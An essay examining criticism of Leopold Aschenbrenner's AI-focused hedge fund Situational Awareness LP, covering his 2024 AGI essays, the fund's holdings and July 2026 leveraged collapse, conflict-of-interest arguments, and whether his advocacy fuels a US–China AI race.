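# Criticism of Situational Awareness LP: profiting from advocacy about the AGI race

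## What the essays urged and how the fund makes money

Situational Awareness LP is a San Francisco hedge fund that bets on the growth of artificial intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, launched it in 2024, around the time he published a series of essays under the same name. In the essays he forecast that AI would soon match or surpass people at most intellectual work, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), and urged the United States to get there ahead of China. The fund owns shares in companies that supply the chips, data centres and electricity for that effort. Critics say that Aschenbrenner's financial stake biases his advice, that his advocacy helps cause the race he describes, and that his investing speeds up a technology he considers dangerous.

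### The author and the essays

Aschenbrenner, who comes from Germany, graduated from Columbia University at 19. He worked for the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, and in 2023 joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (2025), by the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman, gives both sides' accounts of why. The company accused him of leaking internal information. He says he had only sent a brainstorming document on safety and security to three outside researchers for comment, which he called normal practice there, and that the real reason for his dismissal was a memo he wrote criticising OpenAI's defences against foreign theft. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that his security complaints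 led to the dismissal.

Two months later, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* (2024) online, a 165-page series of essays that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He reached the date by extending trend lines. He estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms multiplied this by about three again, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. Four years of such progress had separated GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compared to a clever secondary-school pupil, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027. He argued that AI systems would then take over AI research and produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, before the end of the decade.

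Most of the money in this forecast goes into building the chips, data centres and power supply that advanced AI needs. Aschenbrenner's essay *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* gives rough figures for the largest single training cluster and for worldwide AI investment.

| Year | Cost of the largest cluster | Power it draws | World AI investment in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | billions of dollars | 0.1 gigawatts | about $150 billion |
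| 2026 | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | about $500 billion |
| 2028 | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | about $2 trillion |
| 2030 | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | about $8 trillion |

A hundred gigawatts is more than a fifth of US electricity production. Aschenbrenner thought electricity was the tightest constraint and natural gas the quickest solution. He estimated that about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants would power the 2030 cluster. He wanted to set aside climate commitments or, failing that, to deregulate broadly, including through exemptions from environmental review and federal powers to override utility rules. He argued that the clusters had to be built in the United States or closely allied democracies, because a Middle Eastern government could seize them or let China steal the models. The essay closes with a hint to investors about Nvidia and the chipmaker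 TSMC, whose prospects he considered "not even close to fully priced in".

His demands on the AI companies were stricter. In *Lock Down the Labs* he predicted that, unless they changed quickly, they would leak the key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He called for data centres cut off from outside networks, intensive vetting of staff, research in secure government-style facilities and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency. He accepted that this would slow the work, but thought it clearly better for American research to run at 90% speed and keep its secrets than to run at full speed and have everything stolen.

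Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* that a lead over China mattered for both military advantage and safety. Whoever led in superintelligence by a year or two, he wrote, could defeat any rival outright. Such a lead would also let the United States stop for, say, six months at a critical moment to check that its systems were under control, while a two-month lead would leave no room for caution. He thought an arms-control treaty was unlikely to hold while the race was close, since either side could gain so much by breaking it. Once America was clearly winning, he argued, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on dangerous uses. In the concluding essay, *Parting Thoughts*, he rejected a simple pause for the same reasons, though he insisted that the safety risks were real.

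He also expected the US government to take charge. *The Project* predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading laboratories will merge more or less voluntarily into a national effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that Congress will pay trillions for chips and power. Aschenbrenner called this a forecast, not a recommendation, but in the same essay he called it the only sane option and said an earlier start would be better, so it is hard to read as a forecast alone.

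Two reviews in 2026 checked the predictions. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which covers evidence up to May 2026, found that most of the technical and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on track, while most of the political proposals had made no progress or had been followed by policy in the opposite direction. Laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and export controls on chips had been loosened. *How did Leopold do* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum for which the AI model Claude did most of the checking, identified AI revenue as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had expected a large technology company to reach $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026, but the highest figure in March was $60 billion. His fund had invested on the basis of the infrastructure forecasts, which did well.

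### What the fund holds

By 23 June 2024, Axios was introducing Aschenbrenner as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI (*Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). His early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the starting capital at roughly $225 million. Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster with long ties to the AI safety field and some experience at Peter Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, became director of research. Goldman quotes a spokesperson as saying that Aschenbrenner has almost all his wealth in the fund. One investor told her that he chose listed shares over start-ups because only the most liquid markets could absorb bets on something as large as AGI.

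Most of those bets are long positions, which gain when a price rises. In early 2026 the largest one on public record was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that generate electricity on site, as Goldman reported in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (2026). The fund also held CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, and several former Bitcoin miners, including Core Scientific, IREN and Cipher Mining. These miners own sites with large power connections and can convert them to AI work far sooner than a newcomer could build a site from scratch. Memory chip makers such as SanDisk, Micron and SK Hynix also became important holdings. The portfolio closely follows the essays, in which Aschenbrenner named electricity as the tightest constraint on the buildout and memory as one of the main bottlenecks in chip production. Outside the stock market, the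 fund bought a stake in Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

The fund also shorted software companies such as Adobe, which means it borrowed their shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. An investor can make a similar bet with a put option, which gains value when a share price falls and can lose no more than the investor paid for it. A call option gains value when the share price rises, and early in 2025 the fund reported calls on about $459 million of shares in the chipmaker Intel.

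Outsiders know of these positions mainly through 13F filings, the quarterly reports that large managers must make to the US securities regulator. A filing covers US-listed securities held on the last day of the quarter, including any options the manager has bought, but leaves out short sales, debts and private stakes. It counts an option at the value of the underlying shares, which is usually far more than the manager paid. A large put option, which is a bet that the shares will fall, raises the total just as a large shareholding does. The $5.5 billion of US share exposure that the fund disclosed in February 2026 therefore does not measure its size or its net bet on AI.

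### Two years of gains and one month of losses

The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and managed more than $1.5 billion by October. In late July 2026, Aschenbrenner reported a gain of 439% for the first six months of the year and asked investors for new money by 1 August, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. Within days he was selling almost everything he could.

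The cause was leverage, the use of borrowed money to enlarge an investment. Suppose a fund has $100 from its investors, borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares. If the shares rise by 10%, the investors gain 40%. If the shares fall by 25%, the investors lose everything. Even a 10% fall leaves the investors with only $60, and the fund's debt is then too large relative to its $360 of shares for the lender, who makes a margin call, a demand for more collateral. Without spare cash, the fund must sell $120 of shares to restore the original four-to-one ratio of shares to investors' money. If the fund is a big holder, its sales lower the price and trigger another margin call.

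In July investors began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off, and several of the fund's main holdings lost 30% or more. Drawing largely on the Wall Street Journal, Roytburg reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (2026) that rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet against the same shares, expecting it to have to sell. The fund's bet against software companies also lost money. Aschenbrenner tried to sell $3.5 billion of the Anthropic stake, but the deal fell through. Before markets opened on 30 July, Ken Griffin's firm Citadel bought most of the listed portfolio at more than 10% below market value, and the proceeds went to the lenders. The fund kept about $10 billion, including its shares in Anthropic. Aschenbrenner told his investors that it had lost 67% in the month but was still up 80% on the year.

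Those percentages agree with one another. A gain of 439% multiplies money by 5.39, and a loss of 67% leaves 0.33 of it:

5.39 × 0.33 ≈ 1.78

That is a gain of about 78% from New Year to the end of July, close to the reported 80%. An investor who put in $100 on 1 July had $33 at the end of the month.

Reports of the fund's leverage are less precise. Roytburg reports three to four dollars borrowed for every dollar of capital, and Stanciuc reports roughly four to one. If the whole fund had borrowed that much, a 30% fall would have wiped out its capital, so the ratio probably describes the listed portfolio and excludes the private stakes.

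Accounts of the fund's peak size differ by a factor of two. Newcomer's *The Abrupt Fall of Situational Awareness Is a Warning Sign* gives both "well over $20 billion" and a reported net asset value of $45 billion, which would mean its assets minus its debts. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the lower figure dates from press coverage in June and CNBC gave the higher one for the start of July. But a 67% loss would have reduced $45 billion to about $15 billion, and the $10 billion that remained implies a peak of about $30 billion. Neither published figure fits well unless investors also withdrew money, and the true peak remains uncertain.

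Aschenbrenner was investing again within about a week, with a $400 million bet. At the end of September the fund held more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian AI cloud company, along with smaller stakes in IREN and other former miners, as Hedgeweek reported in *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* (2026). SharonAI lost 58% of its value in October, but the filing shows the fund's holdings on a single day, so it is not known whether the fund still owned the shares by then. In November Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch with banks and investors, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The plans, none of them final, included borrowing again and possibly raising money in 2027. By then he had about 30 employees, up from eight in June, and was looking for a chief risk officer.

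### Reckless or conflicted

The crash drew a lot of criticism, most of it about competence. *The loss of Situational Awareness*, a July 2026 article in The Verge, mocked wealthy backers for trusting a man in his early twenties who had never managed money and had four investment staff. The article also quoted a 2024 podcast in which Aschenbrenner called not blowing up "task number one and two". A former OpenAI colleague had raised the same doubt to Goldman nine months before the crash. Goldman also found admirers in finance. Graham Duncan, a veteran investor who advises the fund, credited Aschenbrenner with buying in January 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 frightened others into selling.

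Several commentators separate the idea from how he financed it. Newcomer noted that the fund's main holdings still traded far above their prices of a year earlier, and Stanciuc blamed the collapse on risk management. That distinction is fair, but two years of results from largely one bet during a boom are hardly enough to distinguish skill from luck, and much of the size of the gains came from the same borrowing that nearly ended the fund.

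The ethical charges need a different test. A conflict of interest exists when someone's private gain could influence a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. A manager who holds power stocks while advising Washington to build power plants has one, however cautiously he invests. Losing clients' money does not in itself create one. Aschenbrenner's losses therefore neither support nor rebut the three charges, though they did change what he has at stake. The fund exited its short positions and most of its listed shares in July. About half of what remained was its Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $5 billion, which ties his fortune to one of the companies in the race.

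## Whether the fund biases Aschenbrenner's advice

Public documents are enough to establish that Aschenbrenner has a conflict of interest, but whether his investments have changed his advice is a separate question. He would be biased, perhaps without noticing, if he recommended something he would not recommend without the fund. To show this, a critic has to compare his advice with what he would have said otherwise. Showing that he was dishonest, meaning that he gave advice he did not believe, requires evidence of what he privately thinks.

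### The charge and who makes it

The charge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Aschenbrenner advises the public and officials about AI.
2. His fund gains if AI advances quickly and the construction of chips, data centres and power plants goes ahead.
3. A stake of that size can bend a person's judgement.
4. His advice therefore deserves less trust than the same advice from someone with nothing to gain.

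The first premise is easy to support. Goldman reports that policymakers and national security officials passed the essays around, and that by October 2025 Aschenbrenner was talking privately with policymakers and the heads of technology companies.

An early objection from the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic community long concerned about AI risk, was that the fund would give Aschenbrenner a reason to favour faster progress towards AGI even if it reduced safety, because that progress would make him and his investors richer. His backers added to the worry. Patrick Collison, for example, seemed more interested in economic and technological growth than in the dangers of AI, and Aschenbrenner would have to keep his investors happy. The objection came with a concession that his influence on governments would probably matter more than anything the fund did.

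Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for a fund based on the thesis he was urging on policymakers. He wrote that "financial incentives to increase AI hype demand intense scrutiny". He examined the technical assumptions in the essays rather than accusing Aschenbrenner of bias, and concluded that language models could not reason and that AGI by 2027 was doubtful. Progress since then has overtaken most of his objections. His method was still a sensible way to deal with an adviser who has a conflict of interest, since he treated the incentive as a reason to check the argument and not as a refutation of it.

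The journalist Max Read made a different complaint in *A new A.I. influencer is producing some of the most criminal charts*, published the week the essays appeared. He argued that technology investors had turned against effective altruism and its worries about AI but were hawkish on China and keen on defence businesses, so a former safety researcher who wanted their money would do well to present himself as a national security thinker. Read also thought that talk of a race with China was sustaining enthusiasm for AI when progress had slowed, a judgement that now looks wrong. His argument concerns how Aschenbrenner won his backers rather than how the fund's holdings affect his advice, and the fund had only just started. But it identifies an incentive that a list of holdings would not show, because the essays helped to attract the fund's clients. In the podcast interview that accompanied the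 launch, Aschenbrenner said that if markets priced in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x".

In *Das nächste KI-Wunderkind*, a profile in the Austrian magazine Trend, Pucker (2026) reports that members of the AI safety community put the criticism more bluntly, accusing Aschenbrenner of stoking geopolitical fears and profiting from them.

The harshest criticism comes from former OpenAI employees who spoke to Goldman anonymously. One, a governance researcher, said that some people who worry about existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) "basically think he sold out". Another former researcher said that Aschenbrenner either no longer thought the risk was a big deal or was "arguably being disingenuous". Another possibility is that he still believes what he argued in the essays, that the danger is real and an American lead is the best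 protection against it. Someone who believes that can invest in American AI without being disingenuous, even if the belief is wrong.

A third former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that many people agreed with Aschenbrenner but disapproved of raising money from AGI hype, "even if the hype is justified". This objection to profiting from fear would apply even if his advice were sound. Goldman granted her sources anonymity because they worried about the consequences of discussing powerful people. The reason is understandable, but readers cannot check what the sources knew or whether they had grievances. Aschenbrenner declined to comment.

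### How much to discount

The right discount depends on how often an adviser would recommend something that was in fact a bad idea. Take a reader who thinks a proposal is as likely to be good as bad, and an expert with no stake who endorses 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. If the expert endorses this one, the reader should be 80% confident in it:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8

Now suppose that a financial stake leads the expert to endorse 90% of the good proposals that would make him money and 60% of the bad ones. His endorsement now justifies only 60% confidence:

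0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic shows why a stake weakens advice without making it worthless. It also shows why advice that would cost the adviser money deserves extra trust, since he has little reason to give it unless he believes it. Aschenbrenner's motives matter much less when he offers evidence that readers can check, such as the growth in computing power. They matter more when readers have to take his word, as with his impressions from inside the AI companies and his guesses about what China will do.

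### His advice set against the fund's holdings

If Aschenbrenner's stake in the fund biases his advice, the advice should tend to favour the fund. The table compares the main recommendations in his essays with the kinds of investment the fund has made. It also includes a pause in AI development, which he opposes, for comparison. The entries are based on reasoning about likely effects, not on measured price changes.

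| Policy | Suppliers of power, sites and memory chips | Anthropic | Likely effect on the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| More power plants and data centres | More orders, but less scarcity | Cheaper computing power | Gain |
| Tighter security at AI companies | Little change | Higher costs and slower research, but less theft | Small loss or none |
| Government-led project | Large public spending | Possible loss of control and profits | Depends on the size of the Anthropic stake |
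| Keeping a lead over China | More American demand, possibly fewer Chinese sales | Weaker foreign competition | Probable gain |
| A pause | Cancelled orders | No new models to sell | Large loss |

The buildout matches the fund's interests most closely, though not perfectly. Some holdings, such as the former Bitcoin miners and Bloom Energy, profit from the power shortage that Aschenbrenner wants to end. Easier permits and new gas plants would encourage more AI spending but also give these companies more competition. A manager who cared only about those shares might not have called for easier permits.

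Tighter security is the recommendation that favours the fund least. Aschenbrenner accepted that it would slow American research, and he had criticised OpenAI's security before he had a fund. But the advice cost him little when he published it. The fund bought its Anthropic stake in early 2025, according to 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), a Chinese report on his latest investor letter. Stricter rules for AI companies would have imposed a direct cost on a business he partly owns only after that purchase.

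Aschenbrenner has the most money at stake in his opposition to a pause, because a pause would hurt almost everything the fund owns. Here his incentive and his advice agree, without any of the complications above. He argued in the essays that China might not stop, a reason that does not depend on the fund. Only readers who find that reason weak need a financial explanation for his position, and they have grounds to wonder whether his stake makes the reason look stronger to him.

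The fund's bets against chipmakers complicate the second premise. In July 2026 Pucker reported that the fund held put options on Nvidia covering about $1.6 billion, along with others on its rival AMD. Government restrictions on Nvidia's sales could therefore have made the fund money. But betting against Nvidia is different from betting against AI. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that Aschenbrenner expects most of today's companies to lose their value on the way to superintelligence and expects Nvidia to decline. If he is right, faster AI would reward both his holdings in AI suppliers and his bets against the companies that AI displaces.

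July's losses also show that the fund was betting on AI overall. If its put options and short sales had balanced the rest of the portfolio, doubts about AI spending would have left the fund roughly where it was, but it lost 67% in a month. According to 虎嗅网's *前OpenAI研究员阿申布伦纳：AI已开始加速自身研发，2028年或迎来超级智能* (2026), another Chinese account of the letter, short positions in Micron and software companies failed to offset the fall. The fund has since stopped short selling and borrowing but still holds options.

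### The Anthropic stake

The stake in Anthropic had risen about 14.8-fold by the time of the November letter, 凤凰网 reports. Going by Hedgeweek's estimates, it made up about half of the fund shortly before Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. At that weight, a 10% rise in Anthropic's share price adds about 5% to the whole:

0.5 × 10% = 5%

For a fund of about $10 billion, that is a gain of $500 million from a single company. Anything that affects Anthropic in particular, such as a rule on releasing models or a government contract, now affects Aschenbrenner's wealth and his clients' returns.

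Anthropic's listing moved the fund's stake in the company from its private holdings to its public ones. *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that about 70% of the portfolio is now in listed shares and 30% in private companies, and that the fund may reduce its Anthropic position. Anthropic must account for less than 70% of the portfolio, since the fund owns other listed shares. *Kurz vor dem Anthropic-IPO* (wallstreetONLINE, 2026) raises compliance questions about Aschenbrenner's marriage to Avital Balwit, the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive.

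The fund's stake in Anthropic means a government-led project could hurt Aschenbrenner financially. Suppose Washington took control of the leading AI companies and Anthropic's shares lost half their value. If Anthropic is half of the fund, the fund would lose 25%, and its other holdings would have to rise by 50% to make up for it. If Anthropic is a quarter of the fund, the loss would be 12.5%, and the other holdings would have to rise by about 17%. A fund that owned only suppliers would avoid this loss and could gain from the public spending. A loss is far from certain, though, because the government might pay shareholders generously or leave Anthropic in private hands as a contractor.

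Outsiders can look for bias by watching whether Aschenbrenner keeps arguing for a national project. In 2024, when the idea suited a fund that planned to buy infrastructure, he called it the only sane option. If he still argues for it while half of his fund is in Anthropic, his advice on that point will deserve more weight, because a national project could cost him billions. Dropping the idea would look worse, though he might have good reasons for doing so.

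The overall match between Aschenbrenner's advice and his investments shows that he has something to gain, but not that the fund biases his advice. An unbiased person who expects AGI soon and believes that the United States should build it first would give most of the same advice and buy most of the same shares. To show bias, critics still need a case where his advice changed when his holdings did.

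### Forecasts that help the fund

The fund could bias Aschenbrenner's predicted dates for AGI as well as the policies he recommends. As Kannegieter noted, if AGI were ten years further off, governments would have time for safety research and diplomacy and would not need desperate measures to win a race by 2027. An early date therefore supports both the urgency of the advice and the price of the fund's shares.

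A forecaster biased towards his own investments should make more errors in their favour than against them. Most of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts from 2024 have held up, which counts against the idea that he exaggerated to raise money. His clearest error was to overestimate AI revenue, which is consistent with bias. The error was moderate, since 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic had reached an annual rate of $81 billion by October 2026, a few months after he had expected one company to reach $100 billion. This single overestimate is weak evidence of bias, especially since he made it before the fund had built up its portfolio.

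The investor letter of 24 November 2026 deserves more suspicion than the essays. Aschenbrenner had just reported a 65% loss for the third quarter and needed his clients to stay. He forecast "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 and combined annual revenue of more than $1 trillion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2027. Professional investors generally expect Anthropic to reach $120 billion to $200 billion by then. Faisal (2026), in *AI Is Now Building Itself*, reasonably describes Aschenbrenner as "not a neutral observer".

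On the other hand, he wrote the letter for people who already knew what he was selling, and it reached the public only because a stock analyst posted it online. In one of its boldest forecasts, he expects Claude to automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by that November. But he notes that the curve behind those figures is assumed, not fitted to data, a caveat that a salesman could have left out. The AI companies' own figures also give him some reason to expect faster progress. Engineers at Anthropic each deliver more than 45 times as much code as in 2024, according to 虎嗅网.

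### What his defenders can say

Aschenbrenner did not hide the fund. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel listed "starting an AGI investment firm" among the subjects of their June 2024 interview, which accompanied the essays. Aschenbrenner spoke at Stanford that September, and his biography on the event page named the firm and its four main backers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024).

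But disclosing an incentive does not remove it, and a listener who knows that the fund exists may know little about what it owns. The fund's quarterly filings are incomplete, so an official who asks Aschenbrenner about export controls or power plants cannot use them to work out how much he would gain from each answer. A biography on an event page also does not help people who encounter his arguments second-hand.

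His defenders also point out that he has invested almost all his wealth in the fund. Sholto Douglas, a friend and former roommate, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was "literally putting my money where my mouth is", speaking in his voice. Douglas also works at Anthropic, so he is not a disinterested witness. The investment is good evidence that Aschenbrenner believes his forecasts, but it makes his conflict of interest worse. He could lose most of what he has, so it would be harder for him to change his mind about AI than for an adviser with a twentieth of his savings in it.

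The forgone equity is better evidence about his character. When Aschenbrenner left OpenAI, he gave up shares in the company rather than sign an agreement that would have restricted what he could say. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised him for standing up for his beliefs "even at great personal cost", but worried that the new fund might make the situation worse. Someone who turns down money to speak freely is unlikely to be saying whatever pays best. But an agreement to keep quiet is an explicit offer that a person can refuse once, whereas a large investment gradually affects what evidence its owner looks for and which objections he takes seriously, without his ever having to decide whether to accept that influence.

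Finally, Aschenbrenner held many of these views before the fund existed, so it cannot have caused them. He won a grant at 17 after writing a paper on existential risk, according to Read, and a former colleague told Goldman that he had previewed themes from the essays in a talk to OpenAI's staff.

Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in AI before he started the fund. In *Parting Thoughts*, he mentions "going all-in leveraged long Nvidia in early 2023", apparently a bet he made himself with borrowed money more than a year before the essays. Some former colleagues suspected that he had begun planning the fund while still at OpenAI, though Goldman presents this only as speculation based on how quickly he launched it.

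A view can become harder to give up once a person's wealth depends on it, even if he formed it with no money at stake. Of Aschenbrenner's proposals, the six-month pause for safety checks would cost the fund the most if Washington acted on it, and he would have to judge when it was needed while owning shares that it would hurt.

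## Whether the essays help cause the race they describe

Even if Aschenbrenner is sincere and unbiased, his essays could do harm by pushing the United States and China into the race he warns about. Rivals in a race feel pressure to develop AI faster and with less caution because each fears that the other will succeed first. That fear depends on what each side believes about the other, so a widely read forecast of a race can help start one.

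### How a forecast can fulfil itself

The process would go roughly like this:

1. American officials read that China will soon make an all-out effort to build AGI, and believe it.
2. They speed up American development and begin to treat AI as a military matter.
3. Chinese officials notice and decide that they must speed up too, whatever they had planned before.
4. American officials take the Chinese response as proof that the forecast was right.
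5. Neither side trusts the other's promises any longer, so an agreement to slow down becomes harder to reach.

Whether the first step leads to the others depends on what the two governments stand to gain. Suppose each country can hold back or race. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for one country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4 | 0 |
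| Country races | 3 | 1 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, but neither wants to hold back alone. If a country thinks its rival will race with probability p, holding back is worth 4(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + p, so racing is the better choice once p is above one half. An essay that raised officials' estimate from 40% to 60% could therefore start a race that both countries would have preferred to avoid.

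If racing while the rival holds back would bring lasting military dominance, the 3 becomes a 5. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so beliefs about the rival no longer matter. An essay could still start the race sooner by alerting governments to the prize, but it could not cause a race that would otherwise never have happened. Aschenbrenner thinks the world resembles this second case while the two countries are close. Many of his critics think it resembles the first, or could be made to.

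### How the idea might spread

A former strategist in the effective altruism community told Goldman that many people there were annoyed with Aschenbrenner for promoting a "race to AGI" that "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". An early critic of the fund from the same movement had noticed no Chinese counterpart to the essays, and argued that starting such a race gives a country a head start but also guarantees that the race happens. Another reader compared Aschenbrenner to someone selling a map that shows a nonexistent town, which will soon exist if enough buyers and sellers travel there expecting to find it.

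The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, describes how the essays could influence Beijing even if Xi Jinping never read them. American policymakers would come to see AI mainly as a security question, and Chinese officials would copy them. He argues that governments often follow their peers instead of working out what would serve their own interests. His main example is biotechnology. China imprisoned He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, for three years after an outcry among Western ethicists, although American supporters of genetic enhancement used to warn that China would soon be breeding superior children. Hanania would have improved security at the AI companies quietly and said little about China.

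The biotechnology case shows that China does not automatically pursue every technology with strategic uses. It is weaker evidence about AI, because AI's far larger and quicker commercial rewards gave Chinese leaders their own reasons to take an interest.

Gideon Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) focuses more on what happens inside a government once it accepts the security argument. Futerman draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied great powers' responses to dangers such as nuclear weapons and climate change and found that they tended to fail when they put the survival of the nation ahead of the survival of humanity. Futerman argues that Aschenbrenner encourages the same mistake, and counts 31 uses of "national security" in the essays against six of "humanity". The word count is weak evidence. His better argument is that officials who believe national survival depends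 on AI supremacy will race even without a serious competitor, and will treat safety measures as a distraction.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, worries about how other people will use the essays. He admired the essays, and told Goldman he could imagine a general reading them and deciding they required action. He fears that they reached Washington just as people who want to accelerate AI at all costs were gaining power there. Even if Aschenbrenner does not share that view, Aaronson said, his essay "will be used by people who do".

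In *Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner calls the accelerationists dilettantes who deny the risks, and sets out three principles: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up". But an official can adopt the first two and ignore the third. The first two are also easier to turn into policy, since building power plants is a familiar task, unlike controlling a superintelligence.

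Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, points out that the heads of AI companies read the essays too. If they expect Washington to take over any company that gets close to AGI, they may deliberately stay below that point, which would slow the race, or hide how far they have got, which would make the race harder to supervise.

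### The case for a secure lead

Aschenbrenner's defence starts from the premise that superintelligence is coming whether or not he writes about it. In the podcast interview with Patel, he called the risk of waking China "a tough trade-off". He said many people were already thinking seriously about AGI, that he might not have published a year earlier, and that democracies could not prepare without broad public understanding. He also said he would probably have kept quiet if the AI companies could already resist ordinary industrial espionage. He hoped to have more readers in America than in China, but that does not answer Hanania, whose argument depends on American readers.

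He argues in more detail against relying on a treaty. In the interview he said nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because, when each side has 10,000 warheads, secretly building more gains a country almost nothing. Both sides can still destroy each other. If the limit were zero, a single hidden bomb would upset the balance. He thinks an agreement to stop just short of superintelligence would be unstable in the same way, since a country that broke it and got three months ahead could win outright. Each government would know this and expect the other to cheat.

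A close race is therefore the outcome he most wants to avoid. Mowshowitz drew the distinction clearly in a commentary on the essays. He wrote that Aschenbrenner confirmed he was not arguing that the race is all that matters and that America should do everything in its power to win. The argument he does make, in Mowshowitz's reconstruction, has these steps:

1. Superintelligence is inevitable, and how people build and use it will decide the future.
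2. A close race to build it would almost certainly end badly, and so would a rival's victory.
3. The only way to avoid a close race is for the government to take at least partial control of the American effort and secure it against theft.
4. The United States can then use its lead to proceed carefully and to negotiate from strength.

The early critic from effective altruism wrote that this kind of reasoning had softened the objection about race dynamics. If better security alone could preserve America's lead, the country could stay ahead without going faster. The critic still worried that Chinese research would improve too, and that America would eventually have to speed up to stay ahead.

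This is a serious argument, and "win at any cost" is a caricature of it, but it relies on an assumption about China that Aschenbrenner could not support well. He wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* that America must plan for "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort", but said in the interview that he was "really uncertain" how seriously China was taking AGI and had little sense of what its elites were thinking. Defence planners normally assume the worst about an opponent, but that assumption starts the race in the first version of the game above.

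### If the lead shrinks to months

Suppose the United States takes the six-month safety pause that Aschenbrenner wants to keep possible. With a two-year lead, it would still be 18 months ahead afterwards. With a two-month lead, it would finish four months behind:

24 − 6 = 18

2 − 6 = −4

Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* that in the second case "we'd almost certainly race, no holds barred". He meant this as a warning, and added that even a narrow American victory would probably be ruinous. But he did not say what the country should do instead. In *The Project* he imagines officials who see worrying safety test results and want to delay the next training run by three months, only to learn that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He ends the scenario by asking "what should we do?" and answers only that a government chain of command would handle it better than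 a start-up.

If a treaty cannot hold in a close race and a few months' lead could be decisive, as Aschenbrenner argues, racing is the only option left, even though he considers it extremely dangerous. His argument for caution works only while America is comfortably ahead. An official who accepted all of this would have a reason to speed up when the race is close, which is when the danger is greatest.

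Better security may not be enough to keep America comfortably ahead. In *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*, a 2026 podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, Sebastian Mallaby noted that the Trump administration has accused China of reverse engineering American models. A developer can learn a good deal about a rival's model by collecting its answers and training on them. Vetted staff and sealed data centres would do little to prevent that, because it requires no spies or stolen files.

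A government might also fail to use a large lead. Futerman points to the Manhattan Project, which continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and to the Cold War "missile gap", when American officials wrongly believed they were losing a race. Aschenbrenner's plan requires officials to be alarmed enough to build the lead. After years of hearing that survival depended on supremacy, they would then have to accept that they were far enough ahead to stop for six months.

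Mowshowitz questions how much the extra time would improve safety. A few months would be unnecessary if superintelligent systems turn out to be easy to control, and would not help if they are very hard to control. The delay matters only if the difficulty lies in between and work done at the last moment is much more useful than work done earlier. Nobody knows how hard the problem is, though, so a buffer is still worth having as insurance. The disagreement is about how much risk to accept to get one.

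Cheating on a treaty might also be harder than Aschenbrenner assumes. Patel suggested to him that data centres, unlike missiles on submarines, stay in one place and are visible from space, so each side could watch the other's and destroy them if necessary. Aschenbrenner replied that this made the situation worse, because a country falling behind would be tempted to strike first. He expected the United States to end up protecting its data centres with the threat of nuclear retaliation, which he called "a terrible option".

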